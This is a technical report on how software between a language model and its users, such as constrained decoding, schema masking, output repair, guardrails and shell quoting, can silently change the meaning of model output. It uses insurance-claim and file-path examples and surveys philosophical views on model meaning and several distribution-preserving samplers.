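# Middleware that silently changes the meaning of a language model's output

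## The software between a language model and its users

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes only how likely each possible next piece of text is. Other software has to turn those probabilities into a chat reply, a database row or a command that deletes a file. In the process, it picks words, checks their form, corrects errors and applies policies. In this report, "middleware" means any software between a model's probabilities and the person or program that receives the result.

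Middleware can change what a language model's answer means. The emitted output is the text the model produced, before any later software processed it. The delivered output is the text or action that reached the user or the receiving program. A silent change is a difference in meaning between what the model emitted, or would have emitted, and what was delivered, with no notice to the affected party. The provider supplies the model or AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work or service. The uninformed party varies, and a deployer may know about a change that its customers do not.

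Software also edits prompts. For example, when a developer asks Claude for a fixed format, Anthropic adds a system prompt describing that format, according to the *Structured outputs* page of its developer documentation. These edits happen before the model computes any probability for its answer, so they are outside the scope of this report.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Bryn Mawr College's lecture slides *20 LLMs* (2025) describe generation in two steps. The first computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, and the second samples, or draws, one token from that distribution. The new token is added to the text and the two steps repeat, so no finished answer exists before sampling begins.

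The program that does the drawing is the sampler, and its settings matter a good deal. Another set of slides, University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, continues the words "The city of Paris is" in several ways. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the whole distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of picking one. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, here 90%, and gives "known for its stunning architecture". A further setting, the temperature T, divides every token's score s before the scores become probabilities:

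P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens v.

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. So even an ordinary chat reply depends on choices that someone made outside the model.

### JSON, schemas and tool calls

People can understand an answer in almost any wording, but programs usually can't, so they exchange data in fixed formats. One of the most common is JSON, which lists named fields and their values inside braces. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and values that an output may contain. It can restrict a field to a fixed list of values, called an enum.

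The following example is constructed, and later sections return to it. An insurer has a model read claims and return three fields:

`{"decision": "deny", "amount": 0, "reason": "..."}`

The schema allows two values for the decision, "approve" and "deny". One claim is missing papers. Without the schema, the model would have a 60% chance of answering that the evidence is insufficient, a 25% chance of answering "deny" and a 15% chance of answering "approve". The schema excludes the most likely answer, though it is debatable whether that answer is what the model "meant".

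Insurers and other deployers still have good reason to require a schema. Without one, according to Anthropic, output can have invalid syntax, missing fields or inconsistent types. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that even the text "2" in place of the number 2 can break the next program. Training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a model trained on complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark, and 100% once the sampler could pick only tokens that fit the schema. At 93%, an insurer with 10,000 claims a day would get about 700 answers that its software could not use, though a form with three fields should do better than the complicated schemas in that test.

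Anthropic followed with a public beta of structured outputs in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick judge in *The Format Tax* (2026) that structured output is now the default interface between language models and other software.

A tool call is model output that names a program to run and the arguments to give it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model may make another request. The program that drives this loop is called a harness. In *Better Models*, an essay on coding agents, Ronacher (2026) stresses that the signalling is crude, since a tool call is text with special markers around it, which the harness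 or the provider's server has to recognise, read and check. The insurer's model could file its decision by calling a claims program in this way.

### The path of an output

Between the probabilities and their effect there are five points at which software can step in.

The earliest is the sampler. In constrained decoding, it sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and redistributes the removed probability among the remaining tokens. The software must work out the permitted tokens again at each step because they depend on the text so far. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through a field name. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which proposes a method for constraining generated programs, describes the resulting guarantee as concerning "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". The guarantee has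 gaps. A safety refusal overrides the schema, a length limit can cut the output short, and Anthropic warns that a value may come back with the wrong capitalization and no error.

The parser then reads the text into fields. If that fails, the software can reject the output and ask the model again, or it can repair the output by automatically editing the text until it parses or fits. Ronacher came across both approaches. When newer Claude models called the file-editing tool of a harness named Pi, they often got the edit right but added an invented field such as "requireUnique". Pi rejected those calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, filters out unknown fields, accepts alternative names for known ones and converts types. Ronacher read its minified code and found that it does this mostly silently. Repair avoids a failed run and another attempt. Discarding "requireUnique" probably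 did no harm, but another discarded field might have carried a condition.

A guardrail checks the output against a policy and may block, redact, replace or rewrite it. Deployers want one because a model can disclose a stranger's medical history or give dangerous instructions, and the harm cannot be undone afterwards. The intervention can leave the output incomplete. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, a content filter can halt generation in the middle of a JSON object. The response then includes a code stating the cause, but the developer's program can detect this only if it checks for the code.

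A tool call passes through more software before it runs. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five hops for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. The harness packages the arguments, a wrapper passes them to the shell, the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the target program, and that program parses them again. Each parser has its own rules about quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which prints the contents of a variable instead of a word. Yang and colleagues call such a change silent when the result returned to the agent contains no error flag and no parsing or quoting error. Their definition concerns only what the agent is told, but people who rely on the agent usually learn no more than it does.

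The last program turns the JSON fields into a web page or letter for the customer, and its author decides which fields to show. OpenAI, for instance, lets the developer decide whether to show a refusal on the screen.

Any one of these layers could turn "the evidence is insufficient" into a denial while the other four work exactly as they should:

- The sampler blocks every decision except "approve" and "deny", and "deny" is the likelier of the two.
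- With no such block in place, the model emits "insufficient evidence", and a repair rule replaces the unlisted value with the default, "deny".
- The model writes that the claim "cannot be paid until Dr Adler's report arrives", and a privacy filter deletes everything after "paid".
- The model leaves the decision empty in its call to the claims program, a faulty hop drops the empty argument, and the program fills in "deny".
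- The customer's page has two labels and prints "Denied" for whatever is not an approval.

In all five cases, the customer reads much the same thing and isn't told that the model's most likely answer was different. The sampler's case differs for anyone who investigates later. In the other four, a log of the emitted output would still show the missing papers, or at least an empty decision, but an answer blocked by the sampler never becomes text. A plausible explanation for the denial may even appear in its place, because OpenAI's software produces fields in the order of the schema. If the decision is listed first, the model writes its reason after "deny" is already in the text.

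Letting the model reason before it answers does not remove the block. Anthropic applies the grammar only to Claude's direct output, not to its thinking, so the model could conclude in its thinking that the evidence is insufficient and still have to answer with one of two words. The refusal field does not help much either, because it is meant for reporting safety refusals and an incomplete claim is not unsafe. OpenAI warns that a model may make things up when it tries to fit unsuitable input to a schema, and suggests asking in the prompt for empty values in such cases. That works only if the schema accepts an empty value, which the insurer's does not.

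### Intended and accidental changes

Masking tokens, repairing syntax and rewriting text are deliberate interventions, even if whoever wrote the rule never considered a case such as a claim with missing papers. They can have large side effects. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes systems in which an active JSON grammar prevents the model from generating the markers of a tool call. A developer who turns on the grammar to get tidy output also disables the tools, quite possibly without knowing it. This depends on the implementation. Anthropic's grammars, for example, do not apply to tool calls.

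Other changes are accidental. Some come from bugs in the inference engine, the software that runs the model and converts its tokens into text. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported up to December 2024 in five widely used engines. Over 35% had symptoms other than a crash. That figure includes hangs and slow responses, so it doesn't measure how many bugs altered answers, and bug reports don't show how often users encountered them. The paper's list of faulty outputs includes wrongly encoded characters, repeated passages and inconsistent answers, all of which would be missed by a program that checks only whether the engine is running.

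Any real service mixes the two sorts. Companies that host the same open model differ in their protocols, their safety wrappers and the numerical precision at which they store the model (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). A customer can't learn these differences from the model's name alone. One provider's products can also come to behave differently from each other. After users complained that Claude's responses had got worse, Anthropic traced the reports to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not direct access to the model through its programming interface (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

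Quoting errors are the other main accident, and their source is easy to misidentify. A faulty command may come from the model itself, or a later step may have damaged a correct one. *QuoteBench* (2026) tests single shell commands by inspecting the final state they leave behind, and six commercially hosted models using shell tools scored between 85.7% and 98.0% on it. Lost tool calls are also hard to identify. In a set of requests covering 492 prompts that offered tools to Google's Gemma model, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) counts 144 outputs that ended normally with no tool call recognised. The saved Gemma outputs include eight distinct malformed calls, but the total of 144 does not distinguish lost calls from answers that needed no tool.

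Yang and colleagues tested how well a reader of the logs can tell whether the model or the path caused a failure. They took 102 failed commands from real working sessions for which they had reference labels, mostly from two human annotators who agreed. In 56 of them, the path had changed a correct call. A language model used as an automated judge, which read the whole record of each run at once, attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model and none to the path. The record contained the call and the result, and Yang and colleagues note that neither shows what a hop on the path received.

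## What "what the model meant" can refer to

Yang and colleagues could find that the path had changed a correct call only because they had already settled what the call meant. The insurer's claim with missing papers is harder. "What the model meant" can refer to at least four things:

- the contract meaning, which is the action that the emitted text denotes under the rules of the tool that receives it
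- the output intent, which is the model's own probabilities restricted to the outputs that a format allows
- the free answer, which is what the model answers, or reasons towards, when nobody imposes a format
- the communicative intention, which is what a speaker wants to get across to an audience, as the philosopher Paul Grice analysed it

A single output can be faithful in one sense and badly wrong in another.

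### The action that the text denotes

Yang and colleagues define the intended action as what the emitted call means under the tool contract, which is the shell language or argument rules that the tool's description gives the model. For a shell command, the action includes the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working directory, the relevant environment settings and any input. For a tool with named fields, the action is only the values in those fields. Yang and colleagues deliberately exclude the goals of the model and the user, so if the model writes a bad command and the shell runs it as written, the model made the error and the path changed nothing.

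Two different texts can denote the same action. In Bash, a common shell, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` both stand for the same three characters. Yang and colleagues used the receiver's own parser to check for changes in meaning, because a plain string comparison marked 15 of 35 pairs with unchanged meaning as changed. The contract also determines which interpretation counts. Aider, a coding agent, asks the model for Bash but passes the command to the system's default shell, which may be a different one. If correct Bash fails there, its meaning has changed, because the prompt specified Bash.

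Contract meaning is the easiest sense to measure, but it depends only on the emitted text, so it misses any answer that the sampler blocked. If the insurer's model emits "deny" and the claims program files a denial, the contract meaning is intact even if the sampler blocked a different answer. A chat reply to a customer has no tool contract, so someone has to choose another way to test whether an edited version still means the same thing.

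### The probabilities of the valid outputs

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, a method for generating program code under constraints, use "output intent" for something that exists before any text does. Let P(s) be the probability that the model gives to a complete output s. The format makes some outputs invalid. The restricted distribution gives those a probability of zero and keeps the rest in their original proportions, so that for any two valid outputs s and s′:

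P(s | valid) / P(s′ | valid) = P(s) / P(s′)

In the insurer's case, "deny" had 25% and "approve" 15%. If only those two are allowed, their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%, so a system that denies 62.5% of such claims matches the output intent exactly. Blocking all other tokens produces these probabilities when each decision is a single token. Over longer outputs, blocking token by token can distort the proportions, which AdapTrack is designed to avoid. To check for this distortion, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each test problem and computed the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

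A single output can't violate this standard, because either a denial or an approval is compatible with it. The standard also ignores how much probability the format removed. The feasible mass, the share of the model's next-token probability that falls on permitted tokens, is 40% here. If it were 0.04%, split in the same proportions, the restricted distribution would be identical, even though the model would almost never produce either word without the restriction.

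That matters little for code, where the invalid outputs are mostly mistakes, such as calls to functions that don't exist. It matters much more when the excluded output is an abstention such as "insufficient evidence", which may be the best answer available.

### The answer without a format

In the definition of a silent change, "would have emitted" refers to the free answer. A tester can find it by removing the schema and asking again. For the insurer's claim, the most common answer would then be "insufficient evidence" rather than "deny".

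Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that at any temperature above zero a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Two free answers to the insurer's claim would agree only 44.5% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²), so a tester who compared one free answer with one formatted answer and blamed the schema for any difference would often be wrong. The tester has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs, with and without the schema.

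To isolate the sampler, the tester also has to keep the format description in the prompt and lift only the block on tokens. Switching off Anthropic's whole feature, for example, removes the description too, which changes the model's input. Someone must then sort free prose into categories. "Please send Dr Adler's report first" is fairly clear, but "probably not covered, though papers are missing" could count as a denial or as an abstention.

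Stone and Stojnić (2026) note in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that other processing often condenses a model's written reasoning into a summary before the user sees it. When that happens, a user who consults the reasoning to work out what the model meant is reading delivered output, not what the model emitted.

### A speaker's intention

In everyday speech, "what she meant" is what a person was trying to get across. Grice built a theory on this in a 1957 paper. It starts from the speaker's intention to produce an effect in the addressee, such as a belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains. That alone is too weak. A clerk who secretly slips a file into the rejection tray may want a colleague to believe that the claim has failed, but has not told the colleague anything. For Grice, a speaker means that p by an utterance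 if the speaker intends:

(a) the audience to believe that p,
(b) the audience to recognise intention (a), and
(c) this recognition to bring about the belief.

A clerk who says "I'm denying this one" meets all three conditions. The clerk with the tray fails (b).

It is doubtful that a language model can meet them. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbot training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, based on what human raters tend to prefer. Nothing guarantees that training consistently favours texts expressing one proposition over texts expressing another, let alone that it aims to have the user form a belief by recognising an intention.

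Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had already argued that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and text contains only the expressions. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands, A and B, write to each other over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can handle small talk, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that. These replies make sense only because A supplies their meaning. When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

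This prediction about behaviour has held up poorly, since current chatbots give usable answers to requests of that kind. The argument about meaning is narrower than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller exempt training that adds something to text alone, such as linked photographs or programs with tests that state the expected results, and developers now also train chatbots on human ratings.

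Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the text a model is trained on comes with links to the things its words refer to. Suppose that ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, a student who has read one false sentence about Peano, texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Kurt Gödel, who found the proof. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history of use leads back to him, and the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to the community that uses them. They treat whether the model itself refers to anything as a separate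 question.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) draw on the same tradition, externalism, which holds that facts outside a speaker's head help fix what words mean. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer, because a model has just one numerical code for the name. But the model has a single code only where text enters it. Later layers adjust the code to the surrounding words, as Stone and Stojnić describe, so a model can treat the customer and the boxer differently, which makes the objection much weaker.

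Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful, and say readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Cappelen and Dever, in later work, grant ChatGPT beliefs and desires on a par with a human's. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, even when a person produces it. If a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a reminder meant for the doctor's child, the nurse has still received a meaningful instruction. A player who says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket" has said "bat". Stone and Stojnić hold that convention and the history of the words fix what was said, and they leave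 aside whether Claude itself means anything.

Anyone studying middleware can also leave aside whether the model has intentions. A parser can establish the contract meaning, the model's probabilities give the output intent, and repeated runs give the free answer. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from text that the two of them consider meaningless, and a customer who reads "denied" forms a different belief from one who reads "insufficient evidence". The two also observe that a photocopy keeps a book's meaning only if the copier does not significantly alter the text, and middleware often alters it significantly.

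### A file path with single backslashes

The senses come apart most sharply over a mistake that models make on Windows. An agent has to open the file `D:\test\foo.py`, and the model emits:

`{"file_path": "D:\test\foo.py"}`

This is valid JSON, but JSON reserves the backslash for special characters, such as `\t` for a tab and `\f` for a form feed, an old printer command. The model should have doubled each backslash, as in `D:\\test\\foo.py`. A parser that follows the standard returns the wrong path, made up of "D:", a tab, "est", a form feed and "oo.py".

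Release 4.23.1 of AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, had no protection against this because its repair function returns valid JSON unchanged. Later code adds a step before parsing that looks for a drive letter followed by a colon and a single backslash, then doubles the ambiguous backslashes in that string. The program then receives `D:\test\foo.py`, a different path from the one release 4.23.1 produces from the same model output.

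| What "meant" refers to | The parser delivers the tab | The repair restores the path |
|---|---|---|
| Contract meaning | No change (the model made an error) | Change |
| Output intent, if any valid JSON is allowed | No change | Change |
| Free answer | Change | Correction |
| Communicative intention, if the model has one | Change | Correction |

The top two rows depend on rules that people can rewrite. If the tool's description told the model that single backslashes are fine in paths, the emitted text would denote the ordinary path and the repair would only follow that description. Output intent depends on what counts as valid. Suppose the model gives 70% to the path with single backslashes, 28% to the same path with doubled ones and 2% to another existing file, correctly written. If the output only has to be valid JSON, all three qualify, and a repair that raises the doubled version to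 98% distorts the model's proportions. If the path must also lead to an existing file, the version with single backslashes is excluded and the doubled one gets 28/30, or 93%, which is close to the repair's 98%. Li and colleagues use constraints of this sort, such as a rule that any function the code calls must exist.

To get the free answer, a tester could ask the model in plain text which file to use. The model would almost certainly name `D:\test\foo.py`, because plain text has no escape rule to get wrong. Bender and Koller suggest that the gap between an expression's conventional meaning and what its speaker means matters less in programming languages, which are designed to be unambiguous. Here JSON allows exactly one reading of the text, but that reading gives a path nobody wants.

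The repair relies only on the shape of the text, though. An earlier version of the rule matched the Python code `class A:\n    pass\n` as if it were a Windows path, because both contain a single letter, a colon and a backslash. The rule doubled the backslashes in the line breaks, and the agent wrote the whole program to disk as one broken line. The model had escaped everything correctly, so none of the four senses supports that result.

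### Who is not told

When the repair works, the file opens. Unless another part of the agent reports the edit, the model gets no sign that it wrote the path wrongly, and it may well do so again. The user may not know about the edit either, but a developer who has read the source code does, so calling the edit "silent" requires saying who is unaware of it.

For Yang and colleagues, that party is the agent. An error message is not always better than silence. If the path to the shell damages a correct command, the shell may report a syntax error that seems to come from the model's own text. The model then rewrites a command that was right.

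The user is uninformed when, for example, the insurer's customer sees only "Denied". The deployer is uninformed when a supplier changes the underlying software without saying so, for example when a company updates its coding agent and the release notes omit a new repair rule. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines the case afterwards, is uninformed when the records omit the step that changed the output. Informing one of these parties doesn't inform the others, since an auditor can find the change in a log entry that the customer never sees.

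A silent change also differs from a model error. If the insurer's model, with no constraints on its output, misreads a complete claim and emits "deny", the customer gets a wrong decision, but no middleware altered it. The file path example involves both, because the model made an error and the repair then changed the text.

An edit is announced when the affected party is told that the output was altered or stopped. Yang and colleagues built a program that refuses any command it cannot deliver as written and tells the model what did not run and why. AtomCode also announces some failures. If every repair fails, its function passes on the original text so that the real parsing error appears. When a repair succeeds, the function returns only the repaired text, with no marker of the edit, so the calling program would have to compare the two versions to detect it.

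How useful an announcement is depends on what it discloses. If the insurer's letter said that the system can only approve or deny, the customer would know about the restriction but not that the model's most likely answer had been neither.

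## How blocking tokens during generation shifts the answer

The insurer's schema changed the outcome by removing the model's most likely answer. Blocking tokens can also change the ranking of the remaining answers. In a worked example with a code model, an answer that had a 0.20% chance became the most likely output, although a valid answer with a 19.21% chance was still available. This happened without a bug in the software, which checked one token at a time. A token can pass that check even when the format forbids nearly everything the model would write after it.

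### From schema to token

Constrained decoding begins before the model produces anything. The software first compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text arrives. A finite automaton is enough for a simple pattern such as a date, as Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, explain. Formats with nested parts need a pushdown automaton, which can also keep track of open brackets. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

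1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries.
2. The software looks up the current state and sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It adds up what is left, which is the feasible mass α, and divides each permitted token's probability by α so that the total is 1 again.
4. It draws a token from the result and moves the automaton to its next state.

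Some programs save time by drawing a token, checking it, and drawing again if the format forbids it. This gives exactly the same probabilities as masking forbidden tokens.

The shift in answers starts with the test in step 2, which passes a token if at least one valid completion exists, however improbable that completion is, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out. A separate problem is that a model's tokens don't line up with a grammar's symbols. For example, `({` can be a single token that ends one part of a program and begins the next. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in constrained-decoding software, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that it can lower accuracy significantly. Better engineering can fix the mismatch, but the answers still shift even with a perfect mask.

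### The probability of a whole answer

The unconstrained model's probability for a complete output, P(s), is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. Masking divides every factor in that product by the feasible mass at that step. The probability of a valid output of n tokens under masking is therefore

Q(s) = P(s) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The target is the restricted distribution that the previous section called output intent:

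P(s | valid) = P(s) / Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid outputs.

Dividing by Z preserves the relative probabilities of valid outputs because Z is the same for all of them. Masking instead divides by the product of the feasible masses, which depends on the path. If the mask removes 99% of the probability at some step in one answer but not in another, it increases the first answer's probability relative to the second by a factor of about 100.

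*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar permits 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Each has probability 1/32 under the model, so conditioning the model's distribution on validity should give each 1/17. Masking leaves the first digit free, but after a 0 it blocks the 1 at each of the four remaining positions. The feasible mass is 1/2 each time, so the probability of 00000 becomes 1/32 ÷ (1/2)⁴ = 1/2. The mask never blocks a digit in strings that start with 1, so each of them stays at 1/32.

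Masking is exact whenever the product is the same for all valid outputs. The insurer's original schema nearly meets this condition. Both decisions are single tokens that follow the same opening text, so masking distorts their proportions only if the model is more likely to follow the schema in the later fields after one decision than after the other.

### The function that the model hardly considered

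Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a line of Python. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, is writing a function named `matrix_rank` and has typed `return torch.`. The model must then name the library function that computes a matrix's rank. Older versions of PyTorch called it `matrix_rank`, but version 2.0 has only `linalg.matrix_rank`. PyTorch also has `matrix_power`, but that function multiplies a matrix by itself a given number of times.

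| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Unconstrained model | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask shifts the odds from about 96 to 1 in favour of `linalg.matrix_rank` over `matrix_power` to nearly 3 to 1 in favour of `matrix_power`.

The early token "matrix" causes this. The model gives it a probability of 60.46%, almost all of which comes from `matrix_rank`. The mask allows it because `matrix_power` and `matrix_exp` begin the same way. After `matrix_`, the model gives "rank" 99.59%, and the mask blocks it only at this step. The allowed tokens share the remaining 0.41%, so renormalisation multiplies their probabilities by about 244. This step accounts for most of the change in the odds, a factor of about 275. Always choosing the most likely token would not help,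 since "matrix" is the most likely way to begin.

Under the target distribution, `linalg.matrix_rank` would get at least 45%, because the valid outputs hold at most 42.56% of the original probability. `matrix_power` would get at most about 1%. The programmer sees the name of a real function, and nothing in the output shows that the model gave a different one a higher probability.

A list of permitted values can have the same flaw. Suppose the insurer's schema allows "deny" and "approve in full", and for some claim the model gives 55% to "approve in part", 35% to "deny" and 10% to "approve in full". Under the target, the insurer would deny 78% of such claims. Masking allows the word "approve", which has a combined probability of 65%, and then blocks "in part", so the insurer pays in full 65% of the time. Whoever wrote the schema could avoid this by choosing values that start with different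 tokens, but only if they knew about the problem.

Sometimes masking leads to text that has no good continuation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible next token. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) notes that masked generation can also fail to finish, for instance when the model opens one bracket after another.

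### The cost of a low feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the effect of masking with the KL divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions that Li and colleagues use. At a single step, masking shifts the model's distribution by log(1/α), where α is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. The shift is 1 bit when α is 0.5 and 6.6 bits when α is 0.01. This is the smallest possible shift at each step, because no other distribution over the permitted tokens is closer to the model's own. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of these shifts over a whole output the projection tax.

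This total combines two effects. An identity that Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use to compare samplers allows them to be separated:

projection tax = log(1/Z) + KL(Q ‖ target)

The first term comes from the format itself and would remain even with a perfect sampler. The second is the distortion that masking adds. In the example with five binary digits, the first term is 0.9 bits and the second is 1.1, for a total of 2 bits.

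Reddy and colleagues ask a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and to reply only with an object containing an "answer" field. The correct answer is 14, but with masking the model answers 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. The feasible mass, which is the probability the model gives to the allowed tokens, is near zero for the first few tokens because the model is much more likely to begin with ordinary prose than with a brace. But every valid output starts with the same brace and field name, so these low masses cancel when two answers are compared. A sampler that drew exactly from the model's distribution over valid outputs would therefore answer 27 about as often. The error arises because the model has to give its answer before it has done the working, and better sampling from the same prompt can't fix that.

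Reddy and colleagues address this by having the model write a draft with no constraints, then produce the formatted answer under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes both the required format and the right answer more likely. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Across six models and four datasets, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

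Part of that gain comes from generating more tokens. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, drafting raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.0% to 38.2%, but when each method was limited to 600 tokens in total, accuracy rose only from 14.0% to 17.4%. Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the format instructions in the prompt caused the loss in accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, adding the instructions changed accuracy from 71.4% to 71.2%, and then adding the mask lowered it to 43.6%.

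The second stage can change the answer. On MATH500, it turned 16% to 27% of correct drafts into wrong final outputs, depending on the model, and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts. Keeping the draft in a log would make those changes visible, which is an advantage over masking alone. But drafting wouldn't save the insurer's claim, and neither does letting the model think first.

### Samplers that aim at the right proportions

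The simplest way to match the target exactly is rejection sampling. The software lets the model write a complete output with no mask, checks it, and starts again if it is invalid. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which would be 2.5 for the insurer's claim but can be far more. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for database test scripts, only 2 of 500 outputs fitted the grammar.

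Park, Wang and colleagues set out the problem in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding. They showed that the target can be reached token by token if the sampler uses

P(next token | text so far, valid) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × c

where c is the probability that the model, continuing freely after that token, would end up with a valid output. Masking in effect rounds c up to 1 whenever it is above zero. After "matrix" in the PyTorch example, c is well under 1%. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical, so every method below either estimates it or works around it.

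Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that c is 1 everywhere and lowers its estimates each time a sample runs into a forbidden continuation. They proved that it reaches the target in the limit, but it can take thousands of samples to get close, and its estimates can be badly skewed before then. On the database scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than those from plain masking.

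Parys and colleagues attribute ASAp's distortion to the masking it uses to draw each sample. Their method, CARS, lets the model write freely except for continuations that CARS has already ruled out. After each attempt, CARS records the forbidden continuations at every point in the text and subtracts their probability from later draws. They prove that every accepted output, including the first, follows the target distribution exactly and that the acceptance rate never falls, but they don't prove a limit on the number of attempts. CARS does poorly when an error can only appear late in the text, because each failure then rules out very little. On one set of database scripts, neither CARS nor any other exact method produced 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

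Sequential Monte Carlo keeps masking but corrects for it by generating several outputs in parallel. Each partial output has a weight, which the software multiplies by the feasible mass at every step. This restores the factors that masking divided out. Periodically, the software drops partial outputs with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the PyTorch example, a partial output that reached `matrix_` would have its weight cut to 0.41% and would almost certainly be replaced by a copy of one that began with `linalg`. The correction is guaranteed to be exact only as the number of parallel outputs grows. With ten, there is still about a 1% chance that all of them begin with "matrix". Lipkin and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating the feasible mass from a few draws instead of checking the whole vocabulary, and they prove that their estimates are right on average. *Syntactic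 and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that results on actual tasks improve as the approximation to the target gets better, and that smaller models using the method can outperform larger ones.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain, which improves a single output over many steps. It starts from a masked output s. At each step the software keeps part of that output, possibly none of it, rewrites the rest under the mask, and decides whether to accept the new version s′. If it rewrites everything, the probability of acceptance simplifies to

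min(1, product of feasible masses for s′ / product of feasible masses for s)

A chain at `matrix_power` would thus always accept a move to `linalg.matrix_rank`, and would accept the reverse move about once in 275 tries. Every output is valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance to the target shrinks steadily to zero as the number of steps grows. They don't say how many steps a particular task needs. In tests of one model on small program-writing problems, ten steps cut the measured divergence by a factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking, depending on how much text each step rewrote.

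AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, goes back and changes earlier tokens. When it finds that "rank" is forbidden after `matrix_`, it recalculates how likely "matrix" should have been, and the probability drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the token with a probability of 0.91% (0.55/60.46) and otherwise picks a different beginning. Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack returns only valid outputs and that the proportions are right among the sequences explored during decoding. This is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, which is constrained decoding "without distorting" the output intent. The algorithm treats everything it has not yet explored as valid.

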